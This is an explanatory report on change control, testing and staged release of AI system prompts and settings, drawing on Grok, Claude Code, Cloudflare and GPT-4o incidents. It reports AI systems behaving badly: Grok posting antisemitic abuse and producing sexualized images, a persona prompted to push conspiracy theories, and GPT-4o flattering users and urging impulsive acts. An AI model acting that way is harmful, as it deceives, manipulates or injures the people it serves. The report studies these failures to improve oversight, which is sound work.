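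The promise did not prevent the antisemitic posts in July, because they came from an update to code that ran before the bot. A rule that protects only prompt files has no effect when an engineer edits a different file. To cover such edits, the release system would have to require the prompt owner's approval for any update that alters the finished prompt, even if the engineer meant to change something else.

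xAI also promised a team that would monitor Grok around the clock for bad answers missed by its automated systems. In July the company took at least three hours to disable the bot after noticing the abuse, which is not obviously faster than its response in May, although xAI has not said how the new team was staffed by then. A team that spots a problem also needs the authority to switch the product off.

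xAI's later safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025, last updated on December 30), restricts access to the model's weights but still sets no procedure for changing a prompt. xAI uses system prompts as one of its safeguards against requests for help with weapons, and also to tell its models not to deceive users. The framework assigns an owner to each risk and provides for audits, real-time monitoring and anonymous reports by employees. It also states that xAI "may" carry out a postmortem after a serious event.

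xAI's test for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An edit to the prompt could change that rate overnight, and the framework does not require anyone to measure it again.

### Grok's published prompts since May 2025

Outsiders can check only one of xAI's three promises, the publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public was to review "every prompt change". The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* welcomed the step and argued that people have a right to know what an AI is doing. Publication also provides some protection against a bad order from the company's leaders, since outside readers do not work for the person who gave it. This protection requires the published text to match the text in use.

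In July, the published prompts did not match those in use, because the line about offending people was missing. Outside reviewers therefore had no reason to suspect that line. Two days after the abuse, Willison's best guess was that two new lines, which xAI had published that weekend, had caused it. He called xAI's manual process for updating the published prompts inadequate and suggested that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

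A few days later, the public collection of prompts let readers review a change, as promised. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had been searching the web and finding the "MechaHitler" meme, and when they asked for its opinion, it had been looking up what Musk or xAI thought. xAI changed the prompts and, as Willison (2025) reported, shared the details on GitHub, where readers could see the problem, the new wording and a small later correction.

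The collection did not cover every version of Grok. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists what the collection contained in November: prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot, a feature that explains posts, and models available to developers through xAI's API. The list includes none for Grok's personas, characters that users can choose to talk to. Grok's website accidentally exposed those prompts, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One instructed a persona to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as the existence of a secret global cabal.

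Updates also became rare. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 shows the last one on September 2. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found another in November, made three days before the article reported that the X version of Grok was praising Musk absurdly. In January 2026, the published safety instructions were two months old, according to a summary of Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* page, which tracks the collection, listed the last change as six months old. These reports are consistent with a final update in late 2025 and none for about six months afterward.

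The published prompts may still have been accurate during the gap in updates, since xAI might not have changed them, but that is unlikely for a company that edited them several times in ten days in July 2025. The gap also helps reconcile two conflicting judgments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly releasing its full prompts, but by April 2026 Willison considered Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. In July 2026 xAI released the prompts of Grok Build, its coding agent, but Willison found that it had published the code in a single step with no history, so readers could not see how the prompts had changed.

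Publishing an accurate prompt helps only if the company acts on what readers find. The safety instructions that Ars Technica examined told Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women, and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. These instructions stayed in place while Grok was producing sexualized images of women and children. A researcher estimated that it made more than 6,000 sexually suggestive or "undressing" images an hour. Publication helped reporters identify a questionable instruction, but xAI had not announced a correction when they wrote about it.

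Anthropic's record is better but incomplete. It has published the prompts of Claude's web and mobile apps since 2024 and logs changes to them, though Willison found that the published versions omit Claude's tool descriptions. The archive does not cover the API. It also would not have revealed the length limit that harmed Claude Code, which is a separate product. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information and xAI a D, but only one of the ten indicators behind each grade concerns prompts.

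In November 2025 the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their most advanced models. This affects companies that build on those models as well as the public. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, and it answered correctly even when given a different system prompt. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text to the prompt. A company that kept a complete record of its own prompt would still have had no record of OpenAI's text, and no warning if OpenAI changed it.

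### How developers change prompts

Many developers skip the early steps of the procedure, such as recording a change's purpose. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 fairly popular open-source projects. Developers had saved these changes in 931 commits, each a set of edits with a short description. Only 204 descriptions mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, or 7% of all the descriptions, gave specific information about the prompt change.

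The developers added new components to prompts 440 times and removed existing ones 129 times, so the prompts tended to grow. They made about 60% of the changes while adding a feature to the program, so a reviewer may have to notice one new sentence among many lines of new code. The 60% figure is rough, because a language model sorted the commits and similar methods had been only 51% accurate in earlier work.

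Some edits introduced contradictions. In one project, a developer changed an instruction so that the model would write code 150 lines at a time instead of 400, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the same prompt. A reviewer who saw only the edited line would have missed the contradiction. In another project, the prompt included an instruction to write chapters that were "not short", followed by "Keep it short!"

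Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to search for such conflicts. It flagged 205 changes, and the researchers confirmed 15. The true number of conflicts may be higher, because they did not check the changes it left unflagged. More than nine in ten of its warnings were false, and reviewers who get that many false alarms may start to ignore all warnings. The researchers also tried to run the versions of prompts from before and after documented changes, but only 7 of 101 projects had usable tests or example inputs.

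The study covers public projects up to August 2024, so it provides little evidence about large companies with dedicated prompt teams. Later work points to similar weaknesses. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) describes prompts as often managed ad hoc and offers a tool for organizing them inside a programmer's editor. Developers who tried the tool found it easy to use, but this doesn't show that it prevents faults. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) examined files of standing instructions for Cursor, an AI coding tool. In these files, developers often wrote about code quality and maintainability but comparatively little about security.

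### Faults that reviewers miss

A change can pass every review step and still be wrong. Claude Code's reasoning-clearing bug passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic, the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of history, the API and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer could see that the change made Claude Code request that the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. To recognize the harm, the reviewer also had to work out that Claude Code would repeat the request on every turn and what the API would then discard.

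When reviewers all lack the same information, adding more of them helps less than it seems to. If three reviewers each have an independent 70% chance of catching a bug, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the evidence is in a repository that none of them opens, they may all miss it every time.

Anthropic later reran its automated review tool on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the repositories needed to understand the full context, so Anthropic is giving the tool access to more repositories. Opus 4.6 missed the bug even with that context, which suggests that the reviewer's ability also matters.

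The back-test is weak evidence about AI review in general. It involved a single known bug, and Anthropic did not say how many times it ran each model or how many false warnings the models produced. It also did not report how Opus 4.7 did without the extra repositories, so their contribution is unclear. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug, so customers relying on the public models of March 2026 could not have used it for review.

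Reviewers also can't tell how a sentence will affect a model just by reading it. The 25-word limit on Claude Code's messages, for example, looks harmless. Anthropic has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and it now evaluates every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model. It has also added guidance that any change meant for one model should be restricted to that model, as the length limit was not. But the guidance is in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, so an agent or an engineer could overlook it. A release system that rejected any model-specific line without a stated model would be more dependable.

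### Standards and legal duties

The US government's main catalogue of security controls, NIST's SP 800-53, contains most of this procedure. Its control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organization to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposal for its effects on security and privacy, and record its decisions. For the most sensitive systems, the baseline also calls for an automated mechanism that blocks changes until the right people have approved them. Requiring two people to authorize a change is optional. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue, while most private companies that use it do so by choice or under contract. Because each organization decides which changes to control, it could comply without controlling changes to its prompts.

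The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to AI medical devices in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The law applies only to medical devices, but a chatbot operator could treat routine edits similarly by agreeing in advance on what staff may change and which tests the result must pass.

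Incident reporting laws depend mostly on the harm caused, so a wrong setting can trigger them if the harm is severe enough. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act (as quoted by xAI) defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They also include a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another category covers unauthorized changes to a model's weights that lead to death or injury, but not unauthorized changes to its prompt. Neither of Grok's 2025 incidents would have met these definitions.

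The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as a malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition covers malfunctions caused by a setting as well as those caused by the model's weights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. Antisemitic abuse from a misconfigured chatbot might qualify as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but the reporting duty took effect in August 2025, a month after Grok produced such abuse.

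Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers agree to give the AI Office a report on each model. Under a measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the report must include the system prompt. After an incident, the AI Office could compare that prompt with the one in use, provided the developer had kept the report up to date.

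## Testing a configuration before release

A reviewer who reads a changed prompt or setting can only guess at its effect, so an operator has to test the configuration to find out more. The tests range from a format check that takes milliseconds to thousands of runs of the model. The quickest tests should come first, because a configuration that fails one needs no further testing. Speed matters because settings change so often. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes a single tool that handles settings for over 99% of the company's thousands of services, with several sets of changes per second at peak, which is too many for any company to run a long evaluation on each.

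### Format and range checks

A format check confirms that a file has the right structure, for example that the temperature is a number and the model name exists. A range check confirms that each value is within set limits. Both can run automatically whenever a person or program saves a new configuration.

Such a check came too late in the outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give every request a bot score, which its customers can use to block automated visitors. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in its network.

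On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. According to Cloudflare's postmortem (2025), the query retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned columns from a second database, which filled the feature file with duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the new file exceeded the limit of 200 for which the traffic-handling software had reserved memory. Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of entries must have more than tripled to exceed that limit.

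Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed when it loaded the file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The older one kept running without reporting an error but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors.

The file was wrong only when the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated at first. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led staff to suspect an attack. They restored most traffic by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and the remaining services by 17:06.

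The Cloudflare outage involved both a software bug (the query's unstated assumption) and a configuration file that nobody intended. The machines applied a limit on the number of features only as they loaded the file, and the newer software could not continue if the file exceeded it. If the program that produced the file had applied the same limit, it could have rejected the file and left the previous one in use. It could also have checked for duplicate features and for a jump in the total since the last version. Cloudflare has since promised to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users.

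A range check cannot find a bad value within the permitted range, such as a reasoning effort that is valid but too low. It can also miss values that are not in the file. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,398 public projects that use the OpenAI API, vLLM or Transformers, a library for running open models. Developers typically set only two options at a time for Transformers and four for the OpenAI API and vLLM, and left everything else at its default. A useful check therefore has to examine the values after the software has filled in the defaults.

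Some tools check a program's code for missing settings. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such tool, SpecDetect4LLM, on 381 hand-labeled files. The table gives results for four of the tool's nine rules.

| Problem | Correct warnings | False alarms | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version not fixed | 84 | 13 | 14 |
| Temperature not set | 33 | 9 | 15 |
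| No limit on answer length or waiting time | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| No system message | 16 | 0 | 1 |

Across all its rules, 85.5% of the tool's warnings were correct, and it found 76.9% of the problems. The paper's abstract gives 91.3% and 71.8%, but the figures above match the counts in its results. The labeled files contained too few cases of an unset reasoning effort to show whether the tool can find them. Of the tool's 86 errors, 60 occurred mainly because the value was in another file or reached the model through a variable the tool could not follow. This is another reason to check the final configuration rather than the code that produces it.

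### Rules over the whole configuration

A configuration can be contradictory or out of date even when each line is valid. To catch such problems, engineers have the harness assemble a prompt exactly as it would for a real request, then run a program that checks the result against a set of rules. One rule might block a release if the prompt contains any instruction on a list of retired ones. Searching for an instruction's exact words would miss a lightly edited version, so it is safer to give each block of text an identifier and search for that. Other rules might require that every tool the prompt mentions has a definition, or that a statement about internet access matches the network settings.

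*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) applied this idea to the system prompt of Claude Code. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labeled each by its subject and by whether it required, forbade or advised something. Comparing every block with every other under five rules would take 15,680 evaluations, but skipping pairs on unrelated subjects left between 100 and 200. The analysis found 21 problems. Four were direct contradictions, in which one part of the prompt told the agent to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list and another told it never to use the list while saving code. Thirteen were instructions repeated in two or three places with slightly different wording. The copies were consistent at the time, but an engineer who later changed one could easily forget the others.

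Mason judged that a simple program could find 20 of the 21 problems without calling a language model. Those problems had already been found and labeled by hand, so this judgment doesn't measure how many a program would find in a new prompt. Mason also asked ten language models to read the prompt and note anything interesting, and did the same on a smaller scale with the prompts of two other coding agents. This produced 152 findings for $0.27, not counting one model covered by a subscription. In a correction in October 2026, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded whether each finding was right, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

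General-purpose writing rules flag too many prompts to help an operator decide which ones to release. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) describes a test of PromptLint, a program that looks for faults in prompts, on 407 system prompts. PromptLint flagged overlong sentences in 95% of them and vague words of quantity in 87%. It also gave some prompts low security scores partly because they quoted attacks to defend against them.

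Even a specific rule can raise false alarms if it is too narrow. *λ_A* (2026) proposes rules for configuring agents, such as rejecting an agent that may take zero steps or has no stopping condition. The researchers found six alternative ways to stop an agent, including turn limits, in 663 configurations from GitHub. A rule that checked for only one of them would reject working agents. The paper also treats an empty system prompt as an error, on the grounds that it leaves the model's behavior undefined, but models usually answer sensibly without a system prompt.

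Language models can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this approach, tested eight models on the settings of ten widely used programs. The models showed promise but were poor at finding some types of error and biased toward popular settings. That bias matters because most settings are not popular. In Zine and colleagues' data, 79% of the available options appeared in at most a tenth of the projects that could have used them.

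Newer models have high detection rates in some tests. In *SmartHomeSecure* (2026), researchers planted errors in 100 smart-home configuration files. Three models found errors in all 100 files and a fourth in 88. But a program that flagged every file would also have scored 100%, so these figures mean little without a false-alarm rate on correct files.

Models are less reliable at finding faults that depend on several files. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros and colleagues (2026) had models look for misconfigured routers in computer networks and let them choose which files to examine. GPT-5 mini identified 82.6% of the faulty routers and Gemini 3.0 Flash 68.1%. The models nearly always did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, and they had more trouble finding every fault when there were several. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native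 Computing* (2026) reports that a model checking Kubernetes settings found more faults than rule-based tools did, but was inconsistent on files whose effect depended on the rest of the system. An operator using a model to check configurations should therefore give it the whole configuration and run it again after each repair, since it may have missed another fault.

### Tests in the real environment

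A prompt and a settings file can match and still be wrong about the network. An operator can check by running a probe, a small program that tries to do what the configuration is supposed to prevent. Before the Irregular incidents, for example, nobody had confirmed the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic later wrote that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

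A network probe would run before the agent starts, on every machine the agent is meant to use or break into. It would try to connect to an outside server that the operator owns, directly and through any other route, such as a service for downloading software. If any attempt succeeds, the run should stop automatically. The probe should also run on a machine known to be online, because a broken probe would fail to connect everywhere and make an open network look closed. Since someone may change the network during a long run, the probe should repeat at intervals.

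Testers can check permissions the same way, by using the agent's account to attempt a forbidden action on a harmless record. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a more thorough method. An administrator supplies a proposed change and a log of past requests, and the tool tries the change on an isolated instance of the live program to show how it affects access. The instance uses the program's real settings and data, which avoids maintaining a separate test copy that can drift from the live system.

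Programmers usually test ordinary software with settings chosen for the test, so the tests can pass even if the live settings would break the program. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, modified existing tests to use the values an operator was about to deploy. They called these modified tests "ctests". In one case, an operator had changed a setting of the database program HBase from 0.1 to 2, although the valid range was 0 to 1. HBase accepted the value and became slower. A ctest made from an existing test of HBase's scheduler failed when run with the new value.

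Ctests detected 62 of 64 real failures from five programs, or 97%. Thirteen of the failures came from valid settings that exposed bugs in the code, which checking the values alone could not have found. The 97% rate partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers adjusted some tests by hand for settings they knew had caused failures. The automatically generated tests detected 51, or 80%. They also missed 300 of 1,055 errors the researchers planted, mostly because no test ran the affected code or checked the result.

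Sun and colleagues reported that ctests raised no false alarms on 92 configuration files from public software packages. The tests rejected 85 values in those files, but 76 of these were correct in their original environment. Those 76 failed only because the researchers' server lacked certain files or addresses, or because the tests came from a newer version of the program. An operator who ran ctests on a machine unlike the live one would see many such rejections and might reasonably call them false alarms.

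These detection rates probably don't carry over to AI products. In 58 of the 62 failures that ctests detected, the program reported an error, and in only three it ran normally but produced a wrong result. A language model with a bad setting usually reports no error, so a test has to examine its output.

### Comparing token probabilities between servers

Two servers that run the same weights with the same software should give each possible next token nearly the same probability. An equivalence test compares these probabilities, which can reveal a difference too small to change most answers. The probabilities are seldom identical even on correct servers, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the chip and on which other requests the server is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times,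 always chose the most probable token, and still produced 80 different answers. The test therefore needs a tolerance, which engineers can set by comparing servers they know to be correct.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a very cheap version. They send the single letter "x" to each server, ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. After ten requests to each server, they average the values for each token. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two servers' averages for token *i*, and *m* is the number of different tokens seen, the difference between the servers is

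*S* = (1/*m*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

To judge whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups many times and recalculate *S* each time. If fewer than, say, 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, they conclude that the servers differ.

In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the new method scored a randomly chosen altered version higher than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A test based on 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%, and one that compared the wording of answers reached 67%. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly testing for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the algebra questions, and $146 with the wording comparison.

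That experiment altered only the weights, so its results are indirect evidence about wrong settings. The method also cannot detect a wrong temperature, because it uses the probabilities before temperature is applied, and a one-letter prompt cannot reveal a fault that affects only long inputs. A customer can use the method only if the host returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did, but an operator can get them from its own servers.

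Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that also checks how a server chooses each token. Many servers add a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the tested server and a trusted reference start from the same random seed, they add the same numbers and should choose the same token. In the researchers' tests, their choices matched more than 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the test measures how far the total for the server's token falls below the total for the reference's choice, and averages this over many tokens.

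With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test reliably detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed in two 8-billion-parameter models after 100 to 500 tokens. It needed up to a few thousand tokens for smaller faults, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect the wrong temperature when the correctly configured reference servers used different types of chip, because the normal differences between those servers were about as large as the fault's effect. It succeeded when the reference servers used the same hardware as the tested server. A company that runs one model on several types of chip may therefore need a separate reference for each type.

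An equivalence test also gives a clear pass or fail result. After Anthropic described its 2025 server faults, including the TPU misconfiguration, the programmer Mike Hearn objected in a comment quoted by InfoQ that the company's test for the compiler bug only printed numbers for someone to read, and that its planned remedies relied too heavily on evaluations. The objection has some force, because a benchmark score is a very indirect way to find an arithmetic mistake.

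### Behavioral regression tests

An equivalence test can't show whether a deliberate change, such as a new prompt, has made the answers worse, because the change is supposed to alter the probabilities. To find that out, engineers have to run a regression test, which compares how often the old and new versions succeed on a set of tasks. The test can require a large number of tasks.

Suppose the old version passes 80% of tasks and the new one only 77%. The engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If each version gets its own independent set of tasks, the number each needs is

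*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance, and is 0.16 + 0.1771 = 0.3371. The squared difference is 0.0009. The result is about 2,940 tasks for each version.

Many evaluations are much smaller. With 200 tasks per version, the chance of detecting this three-point drop is only about 11%, and roughly a quarter of the time the worse version would score at least as well as the better one. Anthropic has not said how many tasks it used before it released the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, so it is unclear whether its first tests found nothing because they were too small.

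Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Some tasks are hard for any version and some are easy, and with separate sets, one version may score lower just because it got harder tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that using the same tasks removes much of this variation, provided that the two versions tend to find the same tasks hard. If they disagree on a share *f* of the tasks, and the drop is *d*, the number needed becomes

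*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*²

| Share of tasks on which the versions disagree | Only the old version passes | Only the new version passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8% (results unrelated) | 18.4% | 15.4% | 2,940 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 865 |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 430 |

The drop is three points in every row. When the results are unrelated, using the same tasks saves nothing, and the formula gives the same number as before.

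In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend a test for comparing two versions on the same tasks, based on Quinn McNemar's 1947 test. It uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If the change did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either version, like a coin toss. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the old version wins 65 of those. The chance of 65 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.2%, so the new version is probably worse. Treating the same scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would put the chance of a gap this large at about 5%, which is much weaker evidence.

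The researchers used this test on a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.79 points lower than the original across several benchmarks. When they treated the scores as independent, the drop was hard to tell from chance. Under the paired test, chance would produce such a result only about once in 59,000 trials. They also suggest skipping tasks on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, which let them cut one benchmark almost in half. Skipping tasks suits repeated tests of similar changes but is riskier for prompt edits, because a new instruction may break a task that every earlier version passed.

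Engineers can also ask for several answers to each task and average the results, because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the effect for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 tasks. When each model is analyzed separately with one answer per task, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models task by task lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steady answers instead, because it changes the behavior being tested.

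The formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but many evaluations contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software underestimates the standard error, the usual measure of chance variation, by 40 to 60%. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time will do so about 33% of the time.

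Engineers can look for such mistakes by running the test on two samples from the same version, where it should find no difference, and on a version they have deliberately damaged, where it should find one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts an earlier method that used both controls. The earlier method also set in advance how large a difference would count as negligible, which guards against treating a failure to find harm as proof of safety. For example, if two versions get the same score on 200 tasks but disagree on 10% of them, the margin of error is still more than four percentage points in either direction, so the new version could be four points worse. If the two versions really do perform equally well, engineers would need about 6,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than one point.

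### Line-by-line ablation

A regression test compares whole versions, so it can show that a new prompt is worse without showing which line is responsible. Engineers can identify the line with an ablation, in which they remove one line at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and see whether the score rises.

A prompt with more lines takes more runs to test. *Imperative Interference* (2026) used Mason's division of Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and classed 22 of them as removable without breaking the agent's tools or its security policy. Testing the removal of each one takes 22 comparisons, so at least one false alarm is likely. Engineers can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison, but detecting a three-point effect then takes about 1,670 tasks instead of 865, if removing a block changes the result on 10% of tasks.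 Testing the full prompt and all 22 shortened versions would take about 38,000 runs.

These runs cover only one model. The same line can help a wordy model and harm a terse one, so a product that offers three models needs three sets of ablations, or about 115,000 runs. Anthropic has said it will continue ablations of Claude Code's prompt, but has not said how many tasks it will use. Ablating only the lines that have changed since the last release would take fewer runs, and the full procedure could be saved for unexplained drops in quality.

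If engineers know that a prompt is worse and suspect that a single block is responsible, they can remove half the blocks, see whether the score recovers, and repeat with the half that contains the fault. This finds one bad block among 22 in at most five rounds. It can fail if two blocks cause harm only together, because separating them may make the problem disappear. Testing every pair of blocks would take 231 comparisons, and testing every combination would take more than four million.

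A line that makes no difference in an ablation may still be necessary. An instruction about what to do when a user mentions suicide will have no effect on a set of programming tasks, and neither will a security rule that the model wouldn't break on those tasks anyway. Before deleting such a line, engineers need to test it on tasks where it should affect the model's behavior.

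## Gradual release, monitoring and rollback

Users ask questions that no test set contains, so some faults appear only after a release. An operator can limit the harm by giving a change to a small share of users first, which engineers call a canary release, and by keeping the old version ready to restore.

### A canary release, step by step

A shop that has tested a new system prompt for its chatbot can first release it to a small share of traffic, say 5% of conversations. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide for reliability engineers, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version handles only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. A chatbot's operator should keep each conversation on one prompt, because the model's input on every turn includes its earlier answers, and a bad answer produced under the new prompt could spoil later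 answers under the old one.

The engineers also need a comparison group. Comparing this week's answers with last week's is unreliable because people may use a service differently on weekends and holidays. *Best practices for configuring canary*, from the makers of the release management program Spinnaker, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same size and amount of traffic. Any difference between the two is then more likely to come from the change than from, for example, a newly started server's empty cache.

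Next, the engineers choose what to measure. Google recommends picking a few measures, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect problems users would notice. These usually include error rates and response times. A chatbot's operator might add the share of answers that users rate badly, the share of refusals, and the number of failed tool calls. The monitoring system has to report each version separately. In Google's example, a clearly abnormal 20% error rate in the canary produces an overall error rate of only 1%, which could pass for ordinary noise.

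A canary has to run long enough to include busy hours and unusual requests. The bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have revealed it. An operator that releases a new version daily can't wait a week for each one, and Google advises against running several canaries at once because overlapping changes make the results harder to interpret.

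Before a release starts, engineers set a threshold for how much worse the canary may perform than the comparison group. A loose threshold lets bad changes through, but a strict one stops harmless changes, and people begin to ignore it after enough false alarms. In Spinnaker, engineers can mark a measure, such as the error rate, as critical, so that a bad result on it fails the canary regardless of the other scores.

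If the canary fails, the release system sends its traffic back to the old version, which is called a rollback. If the canary passes, the engineers increase its share of traffic, perhaps to 25% and then to 100%, and wait again at each stage. The larger groups can reveal smaller differences.

A more cautious method is to send the new version a copy of each request but show users only the current version's answers. Engineers can then compare how both versions answered the same request. The copies need extra computing power, and the method is risky for agents, because the new version could still delete a file or charge a customer while handling a copy.

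### How many answers to check

A canary can expose a crash almost immediately. If a new version fails 20% of requests, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of the first 20 will fail. A fault that makes a few answers worse takes far longer to find.

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of the canary's answers, the same share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic's routing error misdirected at first. If engineers check *n* of these answers at random, the chance that they include at least one affected answer is 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ. The chance is 55% with 100 answers and 95% with 373. Engineers should sample only the canary because, if it handles 5% of traffic, the fault affects only 0.04% of all answers, and they would have to check 7,488 answers from the whole service for the same 95% chance.

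Reviewers must also recognize affected answers when they see them. If they notice only half, the number of answers they must review rises from 373 to 748, and if they notice only a tenth, it rises to 3,744. Thai characters in an English answer are easy to recognize, and software can check every answer for them. After its TPU fault in 2025, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A slightly worse plan for repairing a program is much harder to recognize, especially for someone who doesn't know the program.

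Ordinary mistakes complicate the search further. If 2% of a healthy chatbot's answers are bad, a sample of 373 from the canary will contain about seven ordinary bad answers and three caused by the fault. A reviewer who found those ten could not conclude that anything had changed. Engineers would have to compare the canary's rate of bad answers, about 2.8%, with the old version's 2%. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, they would need about 6,000 answers from each version. If errors cluster in the same conversations, as they do with sticky routing, engineers should sample only one answer per conversation.

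A 5% canary collects 6,000 conversations in about three hours on a service that handles a million a day, but would need four months on a service that handles 1,000 a day. Small operators therefore can't rely on a canary to find subtle faults, although it can still protect them from crashes and gross misbehavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The fault came from training, not a deployment setting, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release process in unusual detail.

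Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of tasks, and had experienced staff try the model. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behavior with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the staff who tried it felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

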